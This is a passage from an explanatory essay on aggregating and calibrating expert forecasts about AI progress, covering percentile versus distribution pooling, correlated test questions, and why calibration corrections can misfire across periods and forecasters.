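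Averaging percentiles instead of probabilities loses that benefit. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, forecasts made this way failed the calibration test at the 5% level. Pooling whole distributions also improves single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that the errors of a plain average of the experts' medians were typically 1.46 times those of the median of their pooled distribution. Weighting the distributions raised the ratio only to 1.65, so most of the improvement came from pooling them.

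For small risks, the way forecasts are averaged can matter more than which experts are chosen. In FRI's project with 22 participants, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 10%, while the geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%.

### When one surprise settles many questions

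All the calculations so far treat the test questions as independent evidence, but the answers to AI questions tend to be correlated. An expert who missed one advance in language models could get many questions wrong for that reason alone.

Calleo shows that the classical model penalises calibrated experts when the test questions are related. In his simulations with 100 strongly related questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed the test at the 5% level, which should fail only 5% of them. He proposes calculating how many independent questions would carry the same information and using that number in the test statistic. In a study of oil markets and economic growth, 20 test questions carried the information of about 11 independent ones.

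If the same were true of the 20 AI questions, the expert's test statistic would fall from 7.1 to 3.9 and her calibration score would rise from 0.07 to 0.27. Her colleague's score would rise from 0.5 to about 0.73. Hers would rise proportionally more, so her share of the weight would go from about a quarter to nearly half. Both experts' forecasts would be the same, but the evidence that she is poorly calibrated would be weaker.

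Adding more questions of the same kind helps less than one would expect. By Calleo's formula, if the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions can't provide more information than about 14 independent ones answered in quartiles. The estimates are also rough. For the oil study, the equivalent number ranged from about 8 to 14 depending on how he modelled the links between questions. In his simulations, the correction left the combined forecasts about as good as before or slightly worse, so it is useful for showing how little the experts' record on the test questions proves rather than for improving forecasts.

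More fundamentally, an analyst can't tell a biased expert from an unlucky one using one set of outcomes. If half of the outcomes are above her 75th percentile, she may habitually underestimate AI, or a single hard-to-foresee breakthrough may have raised all 20 results together. A curve should adjust her next forecasts only if the cause was a habit. To tell the difference, the analyst needs outcomes from several separate periods, which a standing panel can eventually supply but a single tournament can't.

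### When the pace or the person changes

Even a real bias may not last, because the expert may correct it herself. Suppose her quartiles for a benchmark score are 40, 50 and 60, and the analyst has learned from her test answers to treat her 75th percentile as the median, so he uses 60. She then sees from the same answers that she has been too low, and gives 50, 60 and 70 for the next, similar question. If he still treats her 75th percentile as the median, he will use 70, which corrects her error twice.

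Weighting experts by past answers has a similar problem. During a few years of fast AI progress, the experts who expected it will gain weight, whether they understood its causes or are simply optimists. If progress then slows, the optimists will still hold most of the weight until enough new questions resolve. A plain average avoids this because it ignores past performance, but it doesn't correct errors the whole panel shares.

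A correction fitted to one forecaster can also fail when applied to another. Suppose a cautious forecaster says 70% about events that happen 84% of the time, and the analyst fits a curve with a b of 2. He then applies it to a bolder forecaster, who says 84% about events that happen 70% of the time. The curve raises her forecast to about 97% and her error from 14 points to 27. A single curve fitted to both records would have been a compromise that suited neither forecaster.

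Fitting a separate curve for each person solves this only if each has a long record, and few AI experts do. An analyst can instead start with one curve for the whole panel and adjust it for each member as her questions resolve. The same person may still need different corrections in different fields. The experts in the 2022 tournament expected too little progress in AI and too much in hydrogen and carbon capture, so a single correction fitted to all their technology forecasts would have been too small for AI and in the wrong direction for hydrogen.
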